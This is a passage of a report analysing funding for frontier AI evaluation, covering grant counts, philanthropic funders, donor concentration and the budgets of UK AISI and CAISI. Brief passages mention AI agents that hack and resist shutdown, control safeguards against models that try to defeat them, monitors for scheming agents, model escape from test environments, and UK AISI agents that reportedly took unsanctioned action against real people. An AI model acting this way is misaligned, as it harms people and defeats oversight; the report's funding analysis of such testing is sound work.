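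Pooled funds can make double counting impossible to correct. AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and several companies back UK AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, but nobody has published how much each contributed. Without those figures, a researcher can count either the fund or its backers' totals, but can't include both and subtract the overlap.

In-kind support needs a separate column. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, far more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. But an evaluator can't pay staff with computing, and the supplier's valuation may be well above its own costs. Manifund leaves the promise out of its table. Anyone who includes such support should record who valued it and, if possible, how much computing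 it buys.

### How much of a sample goes to evaluation

Once the totals are clean, each grant still has to be classified as evaluation funding or not. Under a narrow rule, a grant counts only if its title or stated purpose names evaluation, benchmarking or red-teaming. A wide rule includes every grant to a recipient that does such work, whatever the money is for. For universities, the recipient is the particular lab or project.

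The table below applies both rules to two public lists. One contains 25 grants that Open Philanthropy listed around early 2025, 24 with stated amounts. The other is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

| | Open Philanthropy list | Survival and Flourishing Fund round |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 25 | 88 |
| Total amount | $27.9 million | $34.3 million |
| Narrow rule | $0.89 million (3.2%) | $0 (0%) |
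| Wide rule | $5.04 million (18.0%) | $3.35 million (9.8%) |

Taking the lists together, evaluation's share is 1.4% under the narrow rule and 13.5% under the wide one.

Four Open Philanthropy grants meet the narrow rule. The largest is $680,000 to Daniel Kang for research on AI benchmarks. Epoch AI and SecureBio received smaller sums to improve benchmarks, and Berkeley received $100,000 for a red-teaming bootcamp. Only the bootcamp's title mentions anything adversarial, and the bootcamp trains testers rather than testing models. Requiring the word "red-teaming" would reduce the share to 0.4%.

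The wide share depends heavily on whether it includes Epoch's general support of $4.13 million, which makes up 82% of it. Epoch also does a lot of research on AI trends. Without that grant, the share falls from 18% to 3.2%. If the rule covered whole universities, it would add MIT's $3.6 million for research on AI trends and $775,000 for another Berkeley lab, and the share would rise to 34%.

No grant in the other list meets the narrow rule, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes almost every grant as "general support". This excludes even METR's $548,000, although METR's full name includes "evaluation". The wide rule counts METR, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI agents hack and resist being shut down. Adding the Center for AI Safety and a RAND policy centre, which do some evaluation alongside much other work, would raise the share to 13.6%.

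In the same round, matching pledges made up 28% of all the money recommended, but 62% of the money for the four organisations under the wide rule. METR, FAR.AI and Palisade would receive money beyond their preliminary grants only if they found other donors. Applicants could improve their chances by choosing this arrangement, so it doesn't necessarily reflect doubts about their work. But a count that treats the full $3.35 million as paid could be more than $2 million too high.

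Others have sorted the same funders' grants for different purposes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned recipients in the 2025 round to one or two causes based on their websites, and put AI's share at 86%. The rest went to biology and other causes, so even this round wasn't purely AI safety money.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found a much higher share for evaluation, with 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 going to evaluations and benchmarking. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks, so 2024 was an unusual year. The analysis also left out policy grants, which make up about half of the money in the early 2025 list. Excluding the eight policy grants from that list would double the shares to about 6% and 36%. Like the narrow rule, the analysis relied mainly on grant names, and its author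 admits that it contains errors.

Titles can mislead in either direction. A search of Manifund's small grants for the word "evaluation" will miss $20,000 for Inspect Evals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that together received over $5 million from the industry-backed AI Safety Fund, including automated red-teaming for biological risks and a monitor for scheming agents. Under the narrow rule, the red-teaming project counts but the monitor does not, although building it may well involve adversarial testing.

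Multiplying either share by the bulletin's $566 million would give an unreliable estimate, because the sample covers only two funders and wasn't chosen at random. One list covers part of a year and the other a single round, and both include only grants the funder was willing to publish. One of Coefficient's unlisted grants, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, is larger than both lists combined. The wide rule would count all of it because Redwood does adversarial testing, so including it would greatly change the result.

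### What grant records leave out

Most of the testing that developers report doesn't depend on grants. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, to the people who ran them and their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside evaluations, so missing even one source could seriously distort a funding estimate.

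That study counts evaluations rather than money. A standard benchmark run in an afternoon counts as one evaluation, and so does a long study with human participants. Companies could therefore account for much more or much less than 68% of the spending. Working out their share would require their budgets for red teams and computing, which they rarely publish in enough detail.

Grant databases also leave out developers' private contracts with outside testers, although payments under these contracts could be large. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Classified testing is missing as well, and its cost may be hidden inside a defence or intelligence budget.

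Counting people avoids some of these problems, because an evaluator may publish its staff list without publishing its income. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff focused on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. This estimate leaves out advocacy and most research, which the bulletin counts as AI safety, but includes some staff who do assessments other than adversarial evaluation. It excludes the company teams that carried out most of the evaluations in the system cards.

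That headcount is hard to convert into money. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or up to £660,000 per technical employee, while pay is capped at £145,000. The difference has to cover computing, other staff, grants to outside researchers and the institute's other work. An estimate based on salaries alone would miss most of its budget, but applying £660,000 a head to a small nonprofit with free model credits would probably greatly overestimate its spending. A funder who needs a better figure has to ask each evaluator for accounts that list adversarial work and in-kind support separately.

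## Philanthropic funders and the groups they support

Most of the philanthropic money in the public records comes from a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the project management software company Asana. Forbes India's *Change agents* put his personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about another $10 billion in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. They have said they want to give away the vast majority of this money as quickly as they can.

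Coefficient Giving's staff find and investigate grant recipients, and Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who founded Good Ventures, provide most of the money. The same grant can therefore appear in one database under Good Ventures and in another under Coefficient Giving or its old name, Open Philanthropy.

### Coefficient's move to larger grants

Coefficient used to support evaluation mostly through fairly small projects. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, which led to most of its evaluation grants in 2024. A broader call in 2025 offered about $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, according to Longterm Wiki. Around that time it also made some very small grants, such as $37,000 to SecureBio to improve its benchmarks and $70,000 to Epoch AI to improve FrontierMath.

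The grants are now much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It is moving quickly partly because it thinks AI could transform society within a few years, and partly because it expects more donors and wants organisations to be big enough to use the money well when they arrive.

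Redwood Research is the clearest example of a philanthropically funded adversarial tester. It works on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to defeat them, and testing these safeguards involves attacking them. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. That averages more than $35 million a year, over twice what METR said its three main lines of work could use in 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant. That may be about one year of the same award, but Coefficient's own figure is safer to use.

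Epoch AI got $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. This is more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years combined. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, but some of the growth will be in economics, so not all of the grant counts as evaluation funding. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution, probably shouldn't count at all because it is for alignment research (work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend).

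People who want to start a new evaluator can also approach Coefficient. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million for organisations that address catastrophic risks.

### Six other funders

No other funder in this group has comparable resources. The table draws on Manifund's profiles and on what evaluators have published about their donors.

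| Funder | Source of the money | Main interests | Testers supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich clients and donors to its funds | AI and nuclear weapons, among others | METR |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | Reducing extinction risk from AI | METR, FAR.AI, SecureBio, Palisade Research |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Academic science | METR, FAR.AI |
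| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | AI safety in Europe and Asia | METR |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | Urgent gaps | UK AISI, for alignment research |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | Individuals and young organisations | Apollo Research |

Longview mainly advises other people on their giving. It directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Its Frontier AI Fund, which is open to donors giving more than $100,000, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview once gave a target of $200 million for 2026 on a hiring page. It has since taken the page down and now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger", so the $200 million is not a reliable figure.

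Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has long been the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor. The fund recommended $63.13 million in its main 2026 round, nearly twice the 2025 total. Tallinn provided $34.10 million, almost the same as the year before. Practically all of the growth came from Moskovitz, already the largest donor in the field, who provided the other $29.03 million.

Tallinn is particularly interested in ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches. His fund has also announced a prize for getting frontier AI companies to inspect each other under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security problems before a model's release, including ways for a model to escape its test environment. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other donors put in $10 million. This is one of the few philanthropic offers for a specific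 kind of adversarial check, but nobody will get the money unless companies agree to let competitors inspect them.

The foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife gave just over $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. Grants of that size suit a university group with a defined question better than a team that has to be ready to test a model whenever a company finishes one. The foundation closed three more calls for AI safety proposals in 2026. Decisions on two were due by summer, but by 1 November it had announced no winners from any of the three. The head of its AI safety programme had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July.

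Astralis pools donations, with no single donor dominating, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. By August 2026, it had raised more than $60 million that year and aimed to reach about $100 million. It works mostly on international cooperation and building the field in Europe and Asia. It is also considering a programme on oversight of AI companies, which would presumably be more relevant to testers.

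AISTOF and GTR are useful mainly for people who need a modest sum soon. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded AISTOF in 2023 and runs it with a staff of about one. It has made more than 150 grants, and those made through Manifund in 2025 and 2026 averaged about $100,000. It has no open application. Beckers, a German technology investor, set up the foundation behind GTR with his sister Lisa. GTR takes applications at any time and aims to respond within 21 days. Its grants can pay for a researcher's first project, computing, or several years of building an organisation.

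### How METR's income grew

METR's first large grant came from outside the usual AI safety funders. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the conference nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the policy research institute RAND. The donor group includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, which fund causes such as health and education around the world. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. METR was to study what AI agents can do on their own, while RAND concentrated on misuse.

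That leaves about $21 million, presumably for RAND's side of Canary. RAND's *Canary* mentions further support from RAND's own discretionary funds. In September 2025 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, added $10 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. The two Canary partners therefore now have rather different funders.

In its *Progress Report* (2025), published in November, METR asked for $15 million for 2026, or about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, less than 4% of that amount. METR's *Updates* reports roughly $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR plans to spend the money on measuring autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, testing monitoring systems, assessing companies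 and investigating incidents.

How much this gives METR each year depends on how many years the commitments cover. Spread over two years, $71 million is about $36 million a year. Over five years it is about $14 million a year, slightly less than the November appeal. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the six-month figure and reports "annualized" commitments of $142 million. That figure assumes METR will raise as much again in the following six months, and it does not indicate METR's annual budget.

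Staff size gives another rough check. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees in 2026 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. If each employee costs $500,000 a year including computing and overheads (an assumption that could easily be off by a third), METR spends about $17.5 million a year. The new commitments would then last about four years without growth. METR wants to grow, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to find researchers even though it had the money.

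Donations paid for some growth at METR before the August announcement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors, along with strong interest from candidates, for new researchers, a chief operating officer and full-time jobs for some of its infrastructure contractors. The Frontier Risk Report came out in the same period.

METR's *Why donate?* argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. METR thanks a varied group of donors, including people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis and UK AISI, plus pooled funds run by Longview and the German charity Effektiv Spenden. Coefficient is not among them. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor provides most of the budget, in which case having twenty donors would offer little protection.

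Coefficient's absence is also relevant to a claim that spread widely in September 2026. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on Moskovitz's wealth, and Protos reported this without checking it. Some of Moskovitz's money could reach METR indirectly, for instance through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2026. Testing the claim would require knowing how much each donor gave and, for pooled funds, who contributed.

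### FAR.AI's five main supporters

FAR.AI also presents its funding as diverse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for its 2025 commitments: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a research centre at Georgetown University) and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI argues that diversified funding protects its independence and helps it survive changes in what funders want.

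The announcement doesn't break down the $30 million, but the size of the smaller funders' programmes gives a rough limit on how much they contributed. FAR.AI could have received at most about $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, because the fund recommended $3.35 million for FAR.AI, METR and two other testers combined, including $548,000 for METR. Schmidt's project grants averaged about $370,000, and a recent group of AI Safety Fund grants averaged about $460,000. Even if FAR.AI got twice the average from both, the three funders together would have given at most about $4.5 million.

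More than $25 million must then have come from Coefficient, the Georgetown centre and any supporters FAR.AI didn't name. Coefficient is the most likely source of the bulk of it. One of its grants that year was worth $6.65 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. FAR.AI may therefore depend much more on one donor than its list of supporters suggests.

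That $6.65 million was for events and outreach, and much of the rest isn't for testing models either. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a team on technical questions in AI policy, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold a third annual workshop. Some of the new researchers will work on model robustness and detecting deception, which involves adversarial testing. FAR.AI's $30 million is hard to compare directly with METR's $71 million because METR does much less of this wider work.

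### The OpenAI Foundation's plans

The OpenAI Foundation, which gets its money from its stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest philanthropic funder in the field. Its AI resilience programme, one of its three priorities, covers biological threats, cyber attacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme.

In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and would publish them soon, but as of 1 November it had not published a list. If the foundation split the money evenly between the four subjects, model safety would get about $33 million, roughly what Redwood gets from Coefficient in a year. The real amount could be very different, and most of it might go to research on making models safer.

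The team is also small, with three publicly named members in November, when it was still looking for a programme officer for model safety. It has no application route for AI safety work, so evaluators can't plan on this money yet. Some may not want it because of where it comes from.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%, of the roughly $566 million that Manifund's bulletin lists for 2025. Leaving out the Coefficient fund that covers catastrophic risks in general would lower the share to 67%. Coefficient also reports $27 million more in technical safety, security and fieldbuilding commitments than its public database shows for its whole AI fund, and adding that would raise the share to 74%. The bulletin has no 2025 figure for Astralis, but even $20 million would lower Coefficient's share by only about two points. AI safety philanthropy is therefore concentrated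 however these gaps are handled.

Economists often measure concentration by asking how many equally large funders would produce the same result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

Each s is one funder's share of the total. For 2025, N is about 1.8, so the field was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had each given half. For 2026, N rises to about 3.0 and Coefficient's share falls to 54%, but these figures are mostly plans and estimates. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2026, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

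These calculations treat each organisation as a separate source, but some of them share donors. Moskovitz funds Coefficient, provided 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and is one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform that Tallinn also supports. Adding Moskovitz's known contributions to the other two programmes raises the 2026 share from 54%, based on Coefficient's plans alone, to only 56%, because those programmes are small. The overlap matters more to an evaluator that thinks it has diversified its funding. With grants from all three, it would report to three funders but might have only two major donors.

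The 72% figure covers AI safety as a whole, and nobody has published an equivalent for evaluation. Among the larger nonprofits that do evaluation, Redwood and Epoch have very large grants from Coefficient, and FAR.AI probably gets most of its money from Coefficient too. METR seems to be the main exception. Evaluation also receives public money, with £66 million a year going to UK AISI alone, so it depends less on Coefficient than the philanthropic totals suggest.

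### Benefits and risks of relying on one donor

A single large donor can do things that a dozen small ones can't easily coordinate. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. It can also be quick. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. An evaluator with one two-year grant spends less time writing applications and can offer staff more secure jobs.

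Relying on several small funders doesn't always make a group's income safer, because small funders often disappear. The Long-Term Future Fund gave around $5–6 million a year until 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but this seems never to have materialised. The AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's five principal supporters, appears to be winding down. By contrast, Coefficient's giving more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

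The obvious danger of relying on one donor is that the donor leaves. Suppose an evaluator has enough reserves to cover m months of normal spending and gets a share s of its income from one donor. If that donor stops giving and nothing else changes, the reserves last m/s months. With six months of reserves, an evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one donor has seven and a half months to replace that donor. At 30% it would have 20 months, which is probably enough to find another funder without laying anyone off. Donors can also change their minds suddenly. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements.

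A dominant funder's judgement also affects what the whole field tests. If Coefficient's grantmakers think a type of evaluation is unimportant, the people who want to do it have few other places to seek several million dollars. A rejection may not reflect a considered view, since Coefficient expects to turn down many good proposals and says staff time is the main limit on its impact. In a discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named METR and Apollo Research among five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. The commenter was puzzled that millions could sit in an account for another year because nobody had time to investigate where to send them.

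New donors could make funding less concentrated, though many of them may get their wealth from the same few companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what those companies are worth. Existing funding depends less on their value. In late 2025 the couple's Anthropic stake was worth about $500 million, only around 2% of their combined fortune and foundation assets, although it has probably grown a lot since. But if the new money becomes important, a crash in AI shares could reduce donations to evaluators just as the companies were cutting their own testing budgets. METR could take only some of the new money, because it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

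## Government institutes, research grants and contracts

Ministers and legislators decide the budgets of government institutes, often for one year at a time, so this funding can be insecure even though a crash in AI shares would not directly reduce it. The sums they announce may be ceilings, requests or proposals that no institute can spend yet. Institutes also pass some of their money to outside researchers, so the same body can be both an evaluator and a funder.

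### How UK AISI reached £66 million a year

The British government started its AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. UK AISI, which grew out of the taskforce, now reports £66 million per financial year. The £100 million was a starting sum, not an annual budget, so the lower figure isn't a cut. At its present rate, the institute would spend £100 million in about 18 months.

The taskforce probably couldn't have spent that much on testing in its first year because it had so few researchers. According to the AI Security Institute's own list of announcements, 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024, and the technical team had just over 30 people by May. The team has since grown to more than 100.

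Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives a larger figure of £240 million, which the institute was due to get from the government's 2025 spending review. That money probably pays for the annual budget, so adding the two figures would count it twice. According to Carbon Brief's *UK spending review 2025* (2025), the review set day-to-day spending up to the financial year 2028-29 and capital spending up to 2029-30. Counting from 2026-27, £240 million comes to £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. The reported £66 million falls between the two, but none of these figures is necessarily the exact budget for a particular year.

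UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its £240 million was part of £2 billion the department received for a wider AI plan, which also includes support for British AI companies. A future minister could presumably move money between these programmes more easily than if Parliament had set up the institute as a separate body with its own budget.

The £66 million also excludes the AI Security Institute's priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. The institute doesn't say how much computing time it gets or what that time would cost commercially. Another government that spent £66 million without having such facilities would get a smaller institute.

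### What the October 2026 Budget adds

In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI another £120 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern about AI safety, after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the institute's share is for testing new systems, researching their risks and developing technical standards.

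HM Treasury's announcement doesn't give the number of years that the £120 million covers. It does give a period for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs. The missing period makes a large difference to the annual budget:

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Total per year, if the £66 million continues |
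|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60 million | £126 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £106 million |
| Five years | £24 million | £90 million |

The institute's extra £120 million is a commitment over an unknown period. Two years is plausible if the money starts in April 2027 and ends with the current plans for day-to-day spending. Three years is also plausible, as it would match the AI Economics Institute. For now, it is safer to report only the total than to claim that the institute's budget has doubled or tripled.

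The Budget also contained several other items that are easy to confuse with UK AISI's money:

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120 million | Testing and research on advanced AI |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend against cyber attacks |
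| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in important computer systems |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |

In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK groups the first four items as AI security initiatives worth more than £415 million. UK AISI gets 29% of that, so counting the full £415 million as funding for AI testing would overstate the institute's share by a factor of about three and a half.

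The National Agentic Security Unit works on the subject closest to UK AISI's. Professional Security (2026) reports the unit's £40 million separately from UK AISI's £120 million. The unit will deal with agents that have already caused trouble, while UK AISI mostly tries to find out in advance what agents might do. It makes sense to keep the two separate because an institute shouldn't be the only body investigating its own accident, and UK AISI had one in July 2026, when its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

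The biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Most of its money is not for testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, a common subject of evaluations. The laboratory may end up testing some models, and work like SecureBio's would fit there, but HM Treasury's description does not commit it to doing so.

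OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, as much as twice the government's £100 million in cash. As with NVIDIA's gift of computing, though, the credits may cost the companies far less than their stated value. Because the credits are for the laboratory, they don't belong in UK AISI's budget, even as in-kind support. Adding the £120 million, £165 million and £200 million together would give £485 million, about four times what the institute is getting.

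### UK AISI's grants to outside researchers

UK AISI has run several grant programmes since 2024, mostly for work that it doesn't do itself. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on systemic AI safety, which concerns the effects of AI on the institutions and infrastructure that depend on it. It announced 20 recipients in April 2025, so the grants total at most £4 million.

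It later opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same limit of £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists its subjects as preventing misuse, protecting critical systems from failure, keeping humans in control of autonomous systems, and alignment. Adversarial testing could qualify under the first subject, and perhaps others, but so could work that only aims to build better safeguards, so adversarial evaluation probably receives much less than the full £5 million.

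A £200,000 grant is worth about $268,000 at the exchange rate of October 2026. The modest test of Heron in the earlier worked budget cost $420,000, of which $160,000 went on human baselines. One grant would just cover the remaining $260,000. An applicant who wants to compare models with skilled people would need a second funder, or tasks that already have human baselines.

UK AISI's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project. Its first group of 60 projects was announced in February 2026, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. This averages £450,000 per project if the first group gets all the money, and less if the programme keeps some for later rounds. Either way, the projects are probably larger than those of the Challenge Fund.

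The Alignment Project mostly supports alignment research. Some of that research needs adversarial tests, for instance to see whether a training method still works when someone tries to break it. But the project's purpose is to improve models, so it would be wrong to count its £27 million as evaluation funding, even though an evaluation institute runs it. Some of the money also came from companies and philanthropic funders, so not all of it is public.

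UK AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants, but doesn't explain how this relates to the £27 million. The two amounts may overlap, so it is safer to list the programmes individually than to add the amounts together.

The programme most clearly aimed at adversarial evaluation was a bounty that UK AISI announced in November 2024 for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds. A bounty pays for finished work, so it is a poor fit for someone who needs a salary first. But it can attract security specialists who would never apply for a research grant.

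UK AISI also helps other testers by releasing some of its tools for free. One is Inspect, software for running evaluations, which it published in April 2024. Inspect saves its users some engineering costs, but this saving does not appear in grant databases.

### What Congress has given CAISI

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026 (October 2023 to September 2026), according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The nonprofit Redwood Research now receives more than three times as much per year, on average, from one donor.

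The $10 million for CAISI is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement explaining 2026 spending, in which Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement and to give CAISI "up to $10,000,000". NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still comply, as long as it spent enough on AI elsewhere. It could also help CAISI through its other laboratories. When NIST (2025) announced the change from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI, it expected the centre to work regularly with AI programmes elsewhere in the agency.

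NIST's budget office starts from a slightly higher figure for CAISI, $11.0 million, when describing the plans for 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). It doesn't explain the extra million, which may come from other NIST money. The difference is too small to change how well funded the centre appears, but it affects the comparisons with Britain below.

Congress also told NIST to use its 2026 funding to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, including foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. CAISI has since published assessments of models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. It could test these models without the companies' permission because the weights are public.

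Congressional negotiators released the text of the 2026 funding deal on 5 January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year, and the Senate passed it ten days later. A manager who learns the budget in January has less than nine months to plan around it, and recruiting a specialist to government can easily take several of those months.

### Why a House bill is not a budget

In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation sets up or continues a programme in law and can name the amount that Congress thinks it should get. The agency can't spend the authorised money until Congress passes an appropriation, which gives the agency legal power to use money from the Treasury. Congress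 may appropriate less than it authorised, or nothing.

CAISI gets its appropriation through the annual act for the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the science agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* describes. Even if the House bill became law, the centre would still depend on that act every year.

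The bill would still give CAISI a basis in law. In 2025, the Commerce Secretary was able to turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI just by announcing it. A centre established by law would be harder to abolish or redirect, which might make it easier to persuade people to leave better-paid jobs to work there.

The published amounts for CAISI mean quite different things:

| Amount | Period | Status |
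|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Each year, 2024 to 2026 | Appropriated; "up to" this amount in 2026 |
| $28 million | 2027 | Requested by the president |
| $20 million | Each year, 2027 to 2032 | Authorised only if the House bill becomes law |
| $100 million | Each year | Proposed in an amendment, then withdrawn |

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, offered the $100 million amendment. He called $20 million insufficient for all the work the bill assigns to the centre, but he withdrew the amendment because he didn't think anyone could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman also supported an increase, and its senior Democrat said she would have voted for the $100 million. Both parties are therefore interested in a larger centre, but the $100 million figure is little guide to what the work would cost.

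Obernolte also proposed and then withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If the limit stays low, CAISI might have to spend extra money on contractors or computing instead of the additional testers it needs.

The president's request for CAISI is larger than the amount in the bill. Gates and Szakal explain that it would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, and that priorities would include tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and studies of Chinese models. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Excluding CAISI, the laboratories would lose about $132 million, or 16%. Their staff might otherwise have helped CAISI, so its real gain could be smaller than $17 million.

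Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the appropriation was still unfinished six weeks later. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), dated 12 November, is a draft that the Senate Appropriations Committee was preparing to debate and amend. The committee's summary of the bill proposes $1.1 billion for NIST, compared with the $854 million the president requested, but doesn't give an amount for CAISI. When a new appropriation is late, Congress usually keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. For CAISI that would mean roughly $10 million a year, regardless of the president's request.

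### CAISI's lost directors and missing reports

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left in April, within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

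The two departures probably have different explanations. A department official said that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start, and Raman was already looking at candidates for the permanent post (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall's exit may therefore have been less of a crisis than it looked. Burns's removal could do more lasting damage if people with experience at AI companies, who are some of the best-qualified testers available, conclude that the centre won't keep them. UK AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

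The centre also seems to have lost influence. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISI was not among the named participants, although its parent department was.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. The centre may still be testing models and sharing the results privately with officials. Some results should stay private, such as a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model. But without publications, nobody outside the government can tell how much testing the $10 million pays for or how good it is. That makes it harder to argue for a larger budget, even if the work is excellent.

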